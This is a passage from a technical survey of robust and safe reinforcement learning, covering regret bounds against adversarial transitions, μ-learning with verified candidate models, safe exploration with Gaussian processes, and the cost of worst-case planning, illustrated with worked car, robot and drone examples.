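Their agent has a regret of order $T\sqrt{S^3Am}$ against the best worst-case value under the true sets. They also warn that an agent that only averages past outcomes can overestimate its rewards by an amount that grows linearly, as happens in the three-action example. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so the result is mainly about how much data an agent needs. In 2019, *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* had already accepted that the earlier method of Lim and colleagues is statistically efficient but objected that it needs exhaustive computation for each state-action pair.

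Computation is difficult even without states. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies repeated one-step choices, where the adversary may pick any distribution whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The agent has to learn the equations only as far as they affect its reward, and it never needs to learn about options the adversary doesn't use. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, and proves that several small generalizations are NP-hard.

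### Competing with the best policy in hindsight

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, return to the more demanding benchmark that Lim and colleagues avoided, which compares the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. They let an adversary change all the transition probabilities before every episode. The best fixed policy may need a memory, because early transitions can reveal which probabilities are in force. In their small example, memory reduces the best policy's average loss from 2/5 to zero.

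Wang and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^T m}$, which grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With five states at each step, three actions and ten steps, their bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes only after about 70 trillion episodes. An agent can therefore learn in this setting in principle, but in practice Lim and colleagues were right to choose an easier benchmark.

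The outlook is better if the adversary controls only part of the environment. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, assume that transitions are adversarial only at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode, for example where a message passes through a vulnerable router. The agent needs no uncertainty sets. The leading term of its regret is

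$$T\,S^{\Lambda}\sqrt{m\,S\,A^{\Lambda+1}},$$

which is exponential only in the number of adversarial steps. Each further one still multiplies this term by $S\sqrt A$. With five states and three actions that is a factor of 8.7, and the agent needs 75 times as many episodes to bring the average down to the same level.

This algorithm needs as input which steps are adversarial. When that is unknown, Schlisselberg and colleagues run one copy for every possible set of adversarial steps, and a second algorithm learns which copy to follow. Two adversarial steps out of ten would require 45 copies. This approach adds a term that grows as $m^{2/3}$. They suspect that a method that directly infers which steps are adversarial could do better.

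Results on "corrupted" transitions don't solve this problem. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin et al., 2023) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt m+C^P$, where $C^P$ measures how far the transitions are from being fixed. This bound works well when disturbances are occasional. But if even one state is adversarial in every episode, $C^P$ grows in proportion to $m$ and the bound is no longer useful. OLRM was designed for that case.

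### Hidden opponents

Other work keeps the minimax benchmark but treats the adversary as a second player whose moves the agent can't see. The agent doesn't need to know which moves are available to the adversary. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first algorithm for this problem whose average regret goes to zero, with total regret growing as $m^{2/3}$.

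Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, improved the benchmark by using the worst of the policies the opponent has actually played instead of the worst move available to it. If an opponent could make the robot slip half the time but always chooses to do so only 2% of the time, the benchmark on the ramp is 8.8 instead of 5, and an agent that keeps taking the detour has a regret of 3.8 per run.

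The algorithm restarts learning when it detects a change. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret over $m$ episodes grows as $\sqrt m$. In the worst case it grows as $m^{2/3}$, and with a few changes it lies in between. For ten changes in a million episodes, the leading factor is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 in the worst case.

In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reduced the worst case to $\sqrt m$ as well, in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. They first showed why the earlier algorithm couldn't achieve this. Suppose a state causes no loss for the first 990,000 of a million episodes, then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the losses never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 episodes the estimates that the agent uses at the previous step add up to at most 100, while the true losses add up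 to 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce this lag but make the estimates noisier when nothing has changed.

The new bound is of order $T^{3/2}S\sqrt{Am}$, the same form as OLRM's, although $S$ here counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. The agent no longer needs the uncertainty sets, but the opponent must fix its policy before each episode and can't react during it. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because it keeps a separate table for every possible combination of finely rounded predicted losses. For two-step episodes with one starting state and four possible second states, a thousand episodes require about a trillion tables. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same regret is an open question.

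## Keeping several candidate models and discarding those that observations contradict

The algorithms in the last section allow some harm while they learn, because a regret bound limits only the total loss. An agent that must not crash even once can instead learn how cautious to be by keeping a list of models that might be true, taking only actions that are safe under all of them, and discarding any model that an observation contradicts. It starts out as cautious as a robust planner and can take more actions as the list gets shorter.

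### μ-learning

Fulton and Platzer published a method of this kind in 2019 and called it μ-learning, short for model update learning. It extends JSC, which relies on a single verified model. In μ-learning the agent has a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. At every step it does the following:

1. Remove each model whose model monitor rejects the last transition. (On the first step there is nothing to check.)
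2. List the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose one of these actions.
4. Take the action, observe the new state and the reward, and update the learner.

The follower car from the section on verified models is closing on the leader at 6 metres per second. Braking lowers the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second, and speeding up raises it by 1. Suppose engineers know these rates only up to a common factor $p$, which may be 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

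| $p$ | Gap needed to speed up for a second | Gap lost in a second of braking | Closing speed after braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 m | 5.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 1 | 18.75 m | 5 m | 4 m/s |
| 1.5 | 16.1 m | 4.5 m | 3 m/s |

At a gap of 25 metres the agent has to brake, because speeding up would be unsafe if $p$ were 0.5. If a second of braking leaves a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, only $p=1$ fits the observations. The next time the car closes at 6 metres per second, the minimum gap at which it may speed up is 18.75 metres instead of 27.4.

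Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem guarantees that every state the agent reaches is safe if one of the candidate models is accurate, even if the agent doesn't know which one. They prove this by induction, together with the claim that the accurate model always stays on the list. While it is on the list, every action the agent takes has passed that model's controller monitor, so the next state is safe for the same reason as with a single verified model. The accurate model also allows that state, so its model monitor accepts the transition and the model stays on the list for the next step.

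The theorem also requires that, in every state, at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. For the follower car this action is braking, but if another candidate model included a truck close behind the car, there might be no such action. The accurate model's monitor must also never give a false alarm, which some ModelPlex monitors can do. A false alarm in μ-learning permanently removes the true model, whereas in JSC its effect lasts one step.

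### Where the candidates come from

To build the list, Fulton and Platzer use verification-preserving model updates. Such an update takes a model and its safety proof, and returns a changed model with a proof for the changed version. They describe five:

- filling in a parameter that engineers have measured
- replacing a worst-case bound with a closer approximation
- adding a disturbance to the equations and widening the controller's safety margin to match
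- turning a stationary obstacle into a moving one, for example one that circles, so that the controller has to keep clear of the whole circle
- building linear equations, a controller and a proof from recorded data, with no initial model

Engineers would normally run these updates before deployment, because redoing the proofs takes a lot of computation.

*Safe AI for CPS*, an earlier overview by Fulton and Platzer, proposes applying all the updates to all the models repeatedly, up to some depth. This makes it more plausible that one candidate is accurate, because the engineers don't have to write down the accurate model themselves, as long as some sequence of updates leads to it. But the list grows quickly. Five updates applied up to three times in a row can turn one model into 156. Each extra candidate can only reduce the number of permitted actions, so a longer list makes the agent more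 cautious at the start.

### Choosing actions that tell the models apart

In the basic version, the agent discards a model only when the results of its ordinary actions happen to contradict it. If the follower car has matched the leader's speed and holds it, the models for all three values of $p$ predict that nothing changes. The agent could drive like this for hours and still have to allow for weak brakes.

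The active version of μ-learning adds experiments. It gives each model a function that predicts the next state for a given action. If two remaining models make different predictions for the same action, at least one of them must be wrong, so taking that action will shorten the list. At each step, with a fixed probability called the elimination rate, the agent chooses only from such actions, and they must still be safe under every remaining model. For example, the follower car could speed up for a second. If both cars start at the same speed, this is safe under all three candidates when the gap is at least 1.1 metres.

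Fulton and Platzer prove that the list of candidate models shrinks to the true model with probability 1 under a strong condition. In every state, for every wrong model, there must be an action that is safe under all candidates and distinguishes that model from the true one. If there are two wrong models and each step has a 0.1 chance of eliminating one, the chance that any wrong model is left after 50 steps is at most 3.4%.

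Without this condition, an agent that removes a model whenever possible may still fail to identify the true one. In the paper's counterexample, the agent sets a variable $x$ to 0 or 1 at time zero and can't set it to 1 later. After that, $x$ changes at a rate of 0, 5 or $x$, depending on the model. A state is safe if $x$ isn't negative, so both choices are safe under all three models. Suppose the true rate is 0. If the agent chooses 1, $x$ stays at 1 under the true model, grows linearly under the second and grows exponentially under the third, so the agent can tell all three apart. If it chooses 0, $x$ grows only under the second model, so the agent can rule out that model but can never tell the other two apart. An agent that only requires each action to remove at least one model may choose 0. To avoid this, it would have to plan its experiments several steps ahead.

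### The cruise-control comparison

Fulton and Platzer compared μ-learning with JSC in a cruise-control simulator that multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown random factor, which stayed the same throughout each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, JSC crashed 204 times, while μ-learning never crashed and collected much more reward.

This error is lasting, which makes it a harder test than the one-step faults in the 2018 experiments, and JSC crashed about once every five episodes. But the comparison gives μ-learning a large advantage, because its candidates included the right factor, while JSC had a single model without it. μ-learning had no crashes, as the theorem predicts when the true model is on the list. The experiment doesn't show how μ-learning does when the true model is missing. It also has no agent that keeps the whole list throughout, so it can't show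 how much of the reward came from discarding models.

### Candidates that observations make unlikely

μ-learning removes a model only when an observation is impossible under it. Many models give every outcome some probability, so no single observation rules them out. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, use probabilities to decide which candidates to drop.

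Their agent is an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that moves between locations, each of which contains an unknown threat. A short list of threat types describes what the aircraft may observe, how likely the threat is to detect it, and how its state may change. The aircraft keeps a probability for each type at each location, updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and then changes the list for that location as follows:

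- If one type's probability reaches an upper threshold, keep only that type.
- Otherwise, remove every type whose probability is below a lower threshold, but always keep the most probable one.

The remaining types form the credible set. The planner solves the robust Bellman equation over credible sets, using the same type for both the reward and the transition in each minimization, and replans at regular intervals.

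The main theorem bounds the difference between this robust plan and the nominal plan for the most probable types. Let $\Delta_r$ be the largest difference in reward between a remaining type and the most probable one, let $\Delta_P$ be the largest $L_1$ distance between their transition probabilities, and let $R$ be the largest possible reward or cost in one step. The optimal values of the two planning problems then satisfy

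$$\max_s\,\bigl|V_{\text{robust}}(s)-V_{\text{nominal}}(s)\bigr|\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\Delta_r+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_P\Bigr).$$

At $\gamma=0.98$, the discount factor in the first experiment, a difference of 1 in the reward allows a gap of up to 50 in value. The bound is therefore loose until the sets are nearly down to one type each, and it reaches zero when each set has only one type left. If every set shrinks to the true type, the robust and nominal values are equal from some finite time on. The robust and nominal policies are then also equal if each state has a unique best action.

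Choi and Li assume without proof that the sets shrink to the truth. Specifically, they assume that the chance that a location's true type is still in its set tends to 1 as observations of that location accumulate. But under their rule a discarded type never returns, so this chance can never rise. It could tend to 1 only if it never fell, and with Gaussian noise a run of misleading readings can always push the true type below the threshold. The result therefore applies only to runs in which the true types survive.

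The ramp example shows how large this risk is. Suppose the robot's slip rate is either 2% or 20%, initially with equal probability, and the planner drops any candidate whose probability falls below 1%. It drops the 20% candidate after 23 safe crossings in a row. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of such a run is 0.6%, and a standard result on likelihood ratios limits the chance of ever dropping the true rate to about 1%. That may be acceptable for one ramp. For twelve locations with three candidates each, the same argument only guarantees that the chance of dropping at least one true candidate is below about 24%.

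The set may also fail to shrink because the robot avoids the ramp. At a slip rate of 20%, crossing is worth −2 and the detour is worth 5, so the robust planner takes the detour. The robot then never crosses the ramp and learns nothing about it, which leaves the set unchanged. Worst-case planning gives the agent no reason to gather information, so either the task must supply the data or the designer must add experiments, as in active μ-learning. Choi and Li's aircraft gets data from its task because it has to take a sensing action at every location it visits.

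In their first experiment, the aircraft covered 12 locations with three possible threat types for 2,000 steps. The averages over 100 runs were:

| Planner | Observation reward | Times detected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, shrinking sets | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Nominal, most probable types | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Robust, fixed sets | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |

The planner with fixed sets always chose the sensing mode with the best worst case, but threats detected it more than twice as often as they detected the planner with shrinking sets. Each threat type had a sensing mode that suited it better, and a planner could use that mode only after identifying the type. Learning therefore made the aircraft both safer and more productive. In a second experiment with less regular noise, the planner with shrinking sets again had the highest total reward (4,417), but this time the nominal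 planner (−154) did better than the planner with fixed sets (−1,998).

However, the threat type affected only what the aircraft observed and how often threats detected it, not how it moved, so the experiments don't test the method against wrong transition probabilities. Detection reduced the aircraft's reward but didn't end the mission. Every set shrank to a single type, which Choi and Li take as a sign that the planner had identified the threats correctly, but a set can also shrink to the wrong type.

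### Keeping a way back under every remaining model

A finite list is poorly suited to a system like a drone in turbulent air, where the unknown is a whole function. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) replace the list with an infinite set. They fit a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model estimates the unknown function at every point, with an error bar that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The remaining candidates are all the functions that lie within the current error bars and all earlier ones.

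The agent also starts with a safe set, a region in which a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. It follows a plan only if, under every remaining candidate model, the system obeys all the constraints and ends in the safe set. After collecting useful data, the agent can replan from its current state, so it rarely has to return to the safe set, although it always has a way back.

Exploration is harder here than in μ-learning, because an agent that doesn't know the dynamics can't be sure of reaching the states it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues have the agent choose a safe plan that would reach a poorly known state under at least one candidate model. If the drone follows the predicted path, it reaches that state and measures it. If it strays far from the path, the dynamics must have been poorly known somewhere along the way, so the flight's measurements are still informative.

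The SageDynX algorithm stops exploring when the highest return that any remaining candidate model would allow is close to the return that the algorithm can guarantee under all of them. It doesn't try to identify the true dynamics everywhere. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at all times, and after a bounded number of model updates the agent has a policy close to the best that safe exploration can find.

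The guarantee requires bounded noise and fixed, smooth dynamics with a known bound on how irregular they are. The bound on learning time is also very large. For a common type of Gaussian process, it grows as $\epsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\epsilon)^{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. For a drone with six state variables and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is about $10^{12}$, ignoring constants.

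In simulation, SageDynX learned much faster than that. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on a drone tracing a heart-shaped path and on a racing car, and measured how far each strayed from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics. Two other agents strayed about ten times as far in total. One used only its initial data, and the other explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. This is better evidence for learning during the task than the 2019 cruise-control result, because the comparison includes an agent that never narrows down its candidates.

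### When no candidate is true

Suppose the follower car's true factor is $p=0.8$, between two of the candidates. After one second of braking, the measurements contradict all three models, even though the car's brakes are stronger than the agent has allowed for and it ought to be safe. μ-learning as written then permits every action, because it requires an action to be safe under every remaining model and none remain. Discarded models don't return, so this lasts for the rest of the run, whereas JSC would restore its restrictions after the next transition that fits its model.

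A robust planner with an uncertainty set from 0.5 to 1.5 would not have this problem. Fulton and Platzer note that a continuous parameter needs either a discrete list of values or a way to identify the value at runtime. Each candidate in a discrete list should cover a small range, so that the ranges leave no gaps. If observations rule out every candidate, Fulton and Platzer suggest using an unverified model as a last resort. Returning to the most cautious candidate seems safer, and here it would keep the car from crashing.

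If the true model is worse than every candidate, harm can occur before observations have ruled out all the candidates. Suppose the true factor is 0.3. At a gap of 31 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, speeding up is safe under all three candidates, but it actually requires 39 metres. Braking immediately would avoid a crash, but after one second of speeding up, a crash is unavoidable.

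A Bayesian planner, by contrast, never runs out of candidates, because their probabilities always add up to 1. If the ramp's true slip rate is 7% and the candidates are 2% and 20%, then with enough data the planner becomes almost certain that the rate is 2%. It then expects a crossing to be worth 8.8 when it is actually worth 5.8, and the method gives no warning that neither candidate fits.

### When the only test is dangerous

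Sometimes a robot can find out whether a bridge will carry its weight only by driving onto it. The bridge holds under one candidate model and collapses under the other. A robot using μ-learning never runs this test, so it keeps both candidates and always takes the long way round. The safety theorem still holds, but the condition for finding the true model is not met. The robot gives up as much as a robust planner would, even if the bridge is almost certainly sound, because μ-learning uses no probabilities.

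A smaller test can sometimes help, such as having the robot put one wheel on the bridge and measure how far the bridge sags. SageDynX depends on such gradual progress. Prajapat and colleagues guarantee that it will find a good policy, but only among those it can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. If every route to a better policy passes through unsafe ones, no agent restricted to safe policies can find it. Gradual testing also relies on the smoothness assumption, which lets the agent use the bridge's response to a light load to infer its response to a heavier one. A bridge that sags very little before it breaks would violate that assumption.

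### When the environment changes

All these guarantees assume that the true model stays the same. Suppose the follower car has established that $p=1$ and discarded the other values, and then the road ices over and $p$ drops to 0.5. The next time the car brakes or speeds up, the measurements contradict the only remaining model, which leaves the list empty. In Choi and Li's method, the planner keeps updating the probabilities of all the threat types, including those it has discarded. It could therefore assign a discarded type a probability close to 1 and still be unable to plan for it.

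One remedy is to restore the full list of candidate models. Fulton and Platzer do this in a simulation where a car crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The agent restores the list when it moves from the first task to the second. This is safe only if every state in which the first task can end is a safe starting state for the second.

Sudden ice would break that condition. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres is enough when $p=1$, because braking needs only 9. When $p=0.5$, braking needs 18, so if ice appears when the gap is 12 metres, restoring the list comes too late. To be ready for ice at any time, the car would have to keep the 18-metre gap on dry roads too, so it would gain very little from discarding the icy model. If ice forms only in known places, such as on bridges, the agent can restore the list and slow down before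 reaching them.

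## What worst-case planning costs when the nominal model is correct

The cost of conservatism is the return that a cautious policy gives up, compared with the nominal policy, when the nominal model is correct. For example, a car that keeps an 18-metre gap in case of ice gives up some return on every dry day. Bertsimas and Sim called a similar quantity the "price of robustness" in 2004. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it as the performance that a robust design loses in the nominal scenario by hedging against all the others.

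### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a cautious route, which always pays 5, or a fast route, which pays 10 but −20 if the robot fails on the way. The nominal model puts the chance of failure at 0.05, and the uncertainty set runs from 0 to 0.3. The expected returns are:

| Route | Nominal model (0.05) | Worst model (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.5 | 1 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 |

The robust planner uses only the right-hand column, so it chooses the cautious route. Compared with the alternative, this route earns 3.5 less reward per round if the nominal model is correct and 4 more if the worst model is correct.

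The fast route is worth $10-30p$ at a failure chance of $p$, so the cautious route, worth 5, is better only if the true chance is above 1/6. Five-ninths of the uncertainty set lies below that. A planner that treated every value in the set as equally likely would use a failure chance of 0.15, value the fast route at 5.5 and take it.

Now suppose that only the nominal model and the worst model are possible, and let $q$ be the probability that the nominal one is right. The two routes are equally good when

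$$8.5\,q + 1\,(1-q) = 5,$$

which gives $q\approx 0.53$. A planner that is 60% sure of its nominal model should take the fast route, and one that is 50% sure should not. The robust planner takes the cautious route even at $q=0.99$, where it expects to lose about 3.4 per round, or 3,400 over a thousand rounds.

### The trade-off curve

A planner can also give some weight to each column. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that worst-case planning treats the nominal model as just one more member of the set, although it may well be close to the truth. They proposed maximizing

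$$\lambda\,P(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\,R(\pi),$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the nominal model, $R(\pi)$ is its worst-case return and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ this is nominal planning, and at $\lambda=0$ it is robust planning.

If the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability $x$, the weighted sum is $5+(7.5\lambda-4)\,x$. The best $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 when $\lambda$ rises above 0.53, the break-even probability from before. In this example, the weight $\lambda$ acts as the probability that the nominal model is right.

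Few designers could say in advance what $\lambda$ should be. When only the rewards are uncertain, they can choose it afterwards, because Xu and Mannor's method finds the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ in one pass. It solves the problem for one value and then follows the solution as $\lambda$ changes. The best weighted sum is a piecewise linear function of $\lambda$, so the solution changes only finitely often. The result is a curve of policies whose nominal return cannot be raised without lowering the worst-case return. The running time could be exponential in theory, but Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

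They tried it on a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator either replaces the machine at a known price or keeps it running, and the running cost becomes both higher and less certain as the machine ages. The two ends of the curve were:

| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Robust | 18.76 | 25.68 |

The fully robust policy raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. If the costs can only be nominal or worst-case, it has a lower expected cost than the nominal policy when the probability of the nominal costs is below about 0.65. Intermediate policies are often more attractive than either extreme, because the worst-case cost falls fastest with the first small increases in nominal cost.

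Xu and Mannor also ran each policy 300 times with running costs drawn at random from the allowed ranges. The ranges were centred on the nominal costs, so the nominal model was right on average. Policies near the nominal end had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on measures that penalize very high costs heavily. An operator who wants to avoid very high costs can therefore have reason to choose a cautious policy even when the nominal model is correct and they trust it.

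### A compromise that depends on history

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the weighted objective becomes harder to optimize because the best policy may depend on the agent's history. In Xu and Mannor's example, which weights the nominal and worst models equally, the agent moves to state A or state B with equal probability. State A leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model and to state C under the worst model. State B leads to C under both. In C, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that yields 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst.

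If the agent reaches C through B, both models are still possible. The gamble is then worth 6 on average, so the agent should take it. Under the nominal model, A never leads to C, so an agent that reaches C through A knows that the nominal model is wrong. Only the worst model then counts, and the agent should take the sure 5. The policy that chooses based on the path to C scores 6.75, while the best policy that depends only on the current state scores 6.5.

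Xu and Mannor explain that the objective mixes averages over two different probability distributions, which breaks the step-by-step reasoning of dynamic programming. They conclude that the general problem may be intractable. Arriving in C from A contradicts the nominal model, and the best policy then becomes cautious. In this example, putting any weight on the nominal return gives the agent a reason to monitor for such evidence, which pure worst-case planning does not provide.

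### Sets that are too large

Much of the performance lost to worst-case planning comes from the uncertainty set rather than the worst-case criterion. The delivery robot's planner switches to the fast route once the highest failure chance in the set drops below 1/6, and after that worst-case planning loses no performance if the nominal model is correct.

How soon that happens depends on the formula for the set. Suppose engineers make forty trial runs on the fast route and see two failures. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% at 95% confidence, which is low enough for the robot to take that route. With the $L_1$ formula from the section on robust Markov decision processes, the engineers would need about 136 runs with the same failure rate. A designer who uses it must run almost a hundred extra trials or send the robot the slow way unnecessarily.

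The formula can be even looser in larger problems. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) uses a version that allows any action to lead to any state. With 100 states, four actions and a thousand observations of each state-action pair, the radius at 95% confidence is 0.40, so the planner must allow for any action going wrong 20 percentage points more often than it did in the data. If the designer knows that each action has only three possible next states, the radius falls to 0.15 with no new data.

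Petrik and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in an energy trading test. They knew the battery's physics, so they had to estimate only how the price moves between ten levels, not the transitions of all 1,000 state-action pairs.

### Everything going wrong at once

Rectangularity, which allows the worst transition in each state to be selected independently, further reduces performance when the nominal model is correct. Each deviation may be plausible alone, but the planner has to allow for all of them together. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, pointed out that deviations rarely coincide in this way, and proposed an uncertainty set in which at most $D$ states depart from their nominal parameters. $D=0$ gives nominal planning, and $D$ equal to the number of states gives the ordinary robust problem.

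To choose $D$, they assume that the states go wrong independently. If $m$ is the expected number of departures, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is at most

$$m+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

If the model has a 2% chance of being wrong in each of a hundred states, the upper bound on the number of wrong states is 6.6 at 95% confidence. A planner therefore needs to prepare for six bad states rather than all hundred.

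If nature must fix the bad states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. The problem is much easier when nature may spend its departures as the run unfolds and the agent notices each one afterwards. The planner then adds $d$, the number of departures that nature has left, to the state, and works backwards from the end:

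$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\bigl\{N_t(s,a,d),\ W_t(s,a,d-1)\bigr\}.$$

Here $N_t$ is the reward for the action plus the expected value of the next state under the nominal parameters, and $W_t$ is the lowest value this sum can take under any parameters in the state's uncertainty set. Nature either keeps the nominal parameters or uses up one departure. When $d$ is zero, only $N_t$ remains.

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips, and the fast route's failure chance is 0.3 on stormy days and 0.05 on others. An ordinary robust planner allows for ten storms and takes the cautious route every time, for a total of 50. If at most two days can be stormy, taking the fast route every time has an expected total of at least $10\times8.5-2\times7.5=70$, so the planner starts with it. It switches to the cautious route when four trips remain if no storm has come by then, or when two remain if only one has.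 If no storm ever comes, its expected total is 71, compared with 85 for the nominal planner, so the loss from conservatism falls from 35 to 14.

It could fall further, because a robot that takes the fast route on all ten days has the same guarantee of 70 and earns 85 if there are no storms. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study such ties for rectangular sets. In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is zero and every policy earns nothing, so robust value iteration does not favor the second action. At $\xi=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.9$, however, the second action gives a return of 4.5 and the first gives 2.9.

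They look for a policy that is optimal in the worst case and not dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under some. Such a policy always exists, and their algorithm finds it with little more computation than ordinary robust value iteration. Choosing it doesn't sacrifice worst-case performance, but it helps only when several policies tie for the best worst case. In the original two-route problem the worst cases are 5 and 1, so the robot still takes the cautious route.

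In the storm example, the robot must also be able to recognize a storm. Mannor and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption when there is an outside signal, such as bad weather on a helicopter's route or a market crash, or when the bad parameters produce outcomes that the nominal ones almost never do. A failure rate that rises from 5% to 30% with no outside signal meets neither condition.

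The assumption of independence can fail too. Ice makes every ramp slippery on the same day, and a limit of six bad states is then far too low. Factor models, which give the r-rectangular sets described earlier, can handle such shared causes. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, gave an efficient algorithm for these sets and compared them with s-rectangular ones on two small problems. In the following results any single probability could be off by up to 0.09, and the nominal policy's return under the nominal model is 100:

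| Problem | Uncertainty set | Nominal return given up | Worst-case return gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | Factor model | 0 | 0 |
| Machine replacement | s-rectangular | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Choosing drug doses | Factor model | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Choosing drug doses | s-rectangular | 10.4 | 7.2 |

When the nominal model is correct, planning with the factor model loses less than s-rectangular planning in both problems. On the machine, the factor model's robust policy was the nominal policy, so the extra caution of the s-rectangular plan guarded against combinations of errors that a factor model rules out. In the drug problem, the factor model's robust policy gives up 7.1 under the nominal model to gain 0.9 in the worst case, which is a poor trade-off unless the worst case is very likely, whereas the s-rectangular policy recovers most of what it gives up if its worst case is real.

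Goyal and Grand-Clement then drew 10,000 random models from around the nominal one. When the errors in different probabilities were independent, the nominal policy for the machine averaged 97.6 and the s-rectangular policy 95.8. The nominal policy did better even though nearly every sampled model differed from the nominal one, because random errors partly cancel and these were not chosen to target the policy's weak points. Real errors may not cancel in this way. For example, a simulator that ignores friction is wrong in the same direction everywhere.

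*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports that s-rectangular sets typically give better policies than (s,a)-rectangular ones. But more realistic sets tend to be harder to solve. According to *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), shared causes often lead to sets that are not even r-rectangular, for which a Bellman-type equation typically fails. Some of the performance lost to conservatism therefore comes from using less realistic sets so that a plan can be computed at all.

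### Comparing with the policy already in use

A hospital or a company usually has a policy in place, and wants a new one only if it is sure to be at least as good. The standard test, which Petrik and colleagues criticize, accepts the new policy if its worst-case return exceeds the old policy's best-case return. This test judges the two policies under different models, although only one model can be true.

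Their example has two stages. In the first, the old policy earns 0 and the new one earns 1. In the second, both policies do the same thing, and an unknown factor adds either 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but the test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is lower than the old policy's best return, 10.

Petrik and colleagues instead maximize the smallest improvement over the baseline policy $\pi_B$ under any single model:

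$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \bigl[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\bigr].$$

Uncertainty that affects both policies equally now cancels out. The result is never negative, because the planner can always keep the old policy. The new policy can also follow the old one in states where the model is poor and differ from it where the model is good.

The best policy may need to choose actions at random. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of one half under either model.

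This problem is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the transitions under the old policy as known exactly. The old policy's return is then a constant, and an ordinary robust planner can solve the remaining problem. They argue that these transitions are the best known because the old policy usually generated the data. However, the guarantee holds only if the transitions are in fact known exactly.

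In 2016 experiments on a grid that simulated customers using a website, the approximation did much better than the standard test when data were scarce. The policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline. In the energy problem, the approximation was best in most cases, and plain robust planning did about as well as planning as if the model were correct.

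With a baseline, a cautious planner protects the return people already have instead of maximizing the worst-case return. If the delivery company already uses the fast route, the robot stays on it, because switching to the cautious route would lower the return by 5 when the chance of failure is zero. If the company already uses the cautious route, the robot stays on that one.

### Learning from fixed data

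Finding a policy from a fixed batch of data is now called offline reinforcement learning. The agent can't try anything while it trains, so a runtime check can't correct its model at that stage. The errors are also biased, because a planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and among actions that the data hardly cover, the highest estimate is often just the largest overestimate.

The usual remedy is pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its basic form, pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang introduced:

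$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')-\Gamma(s,a).$$

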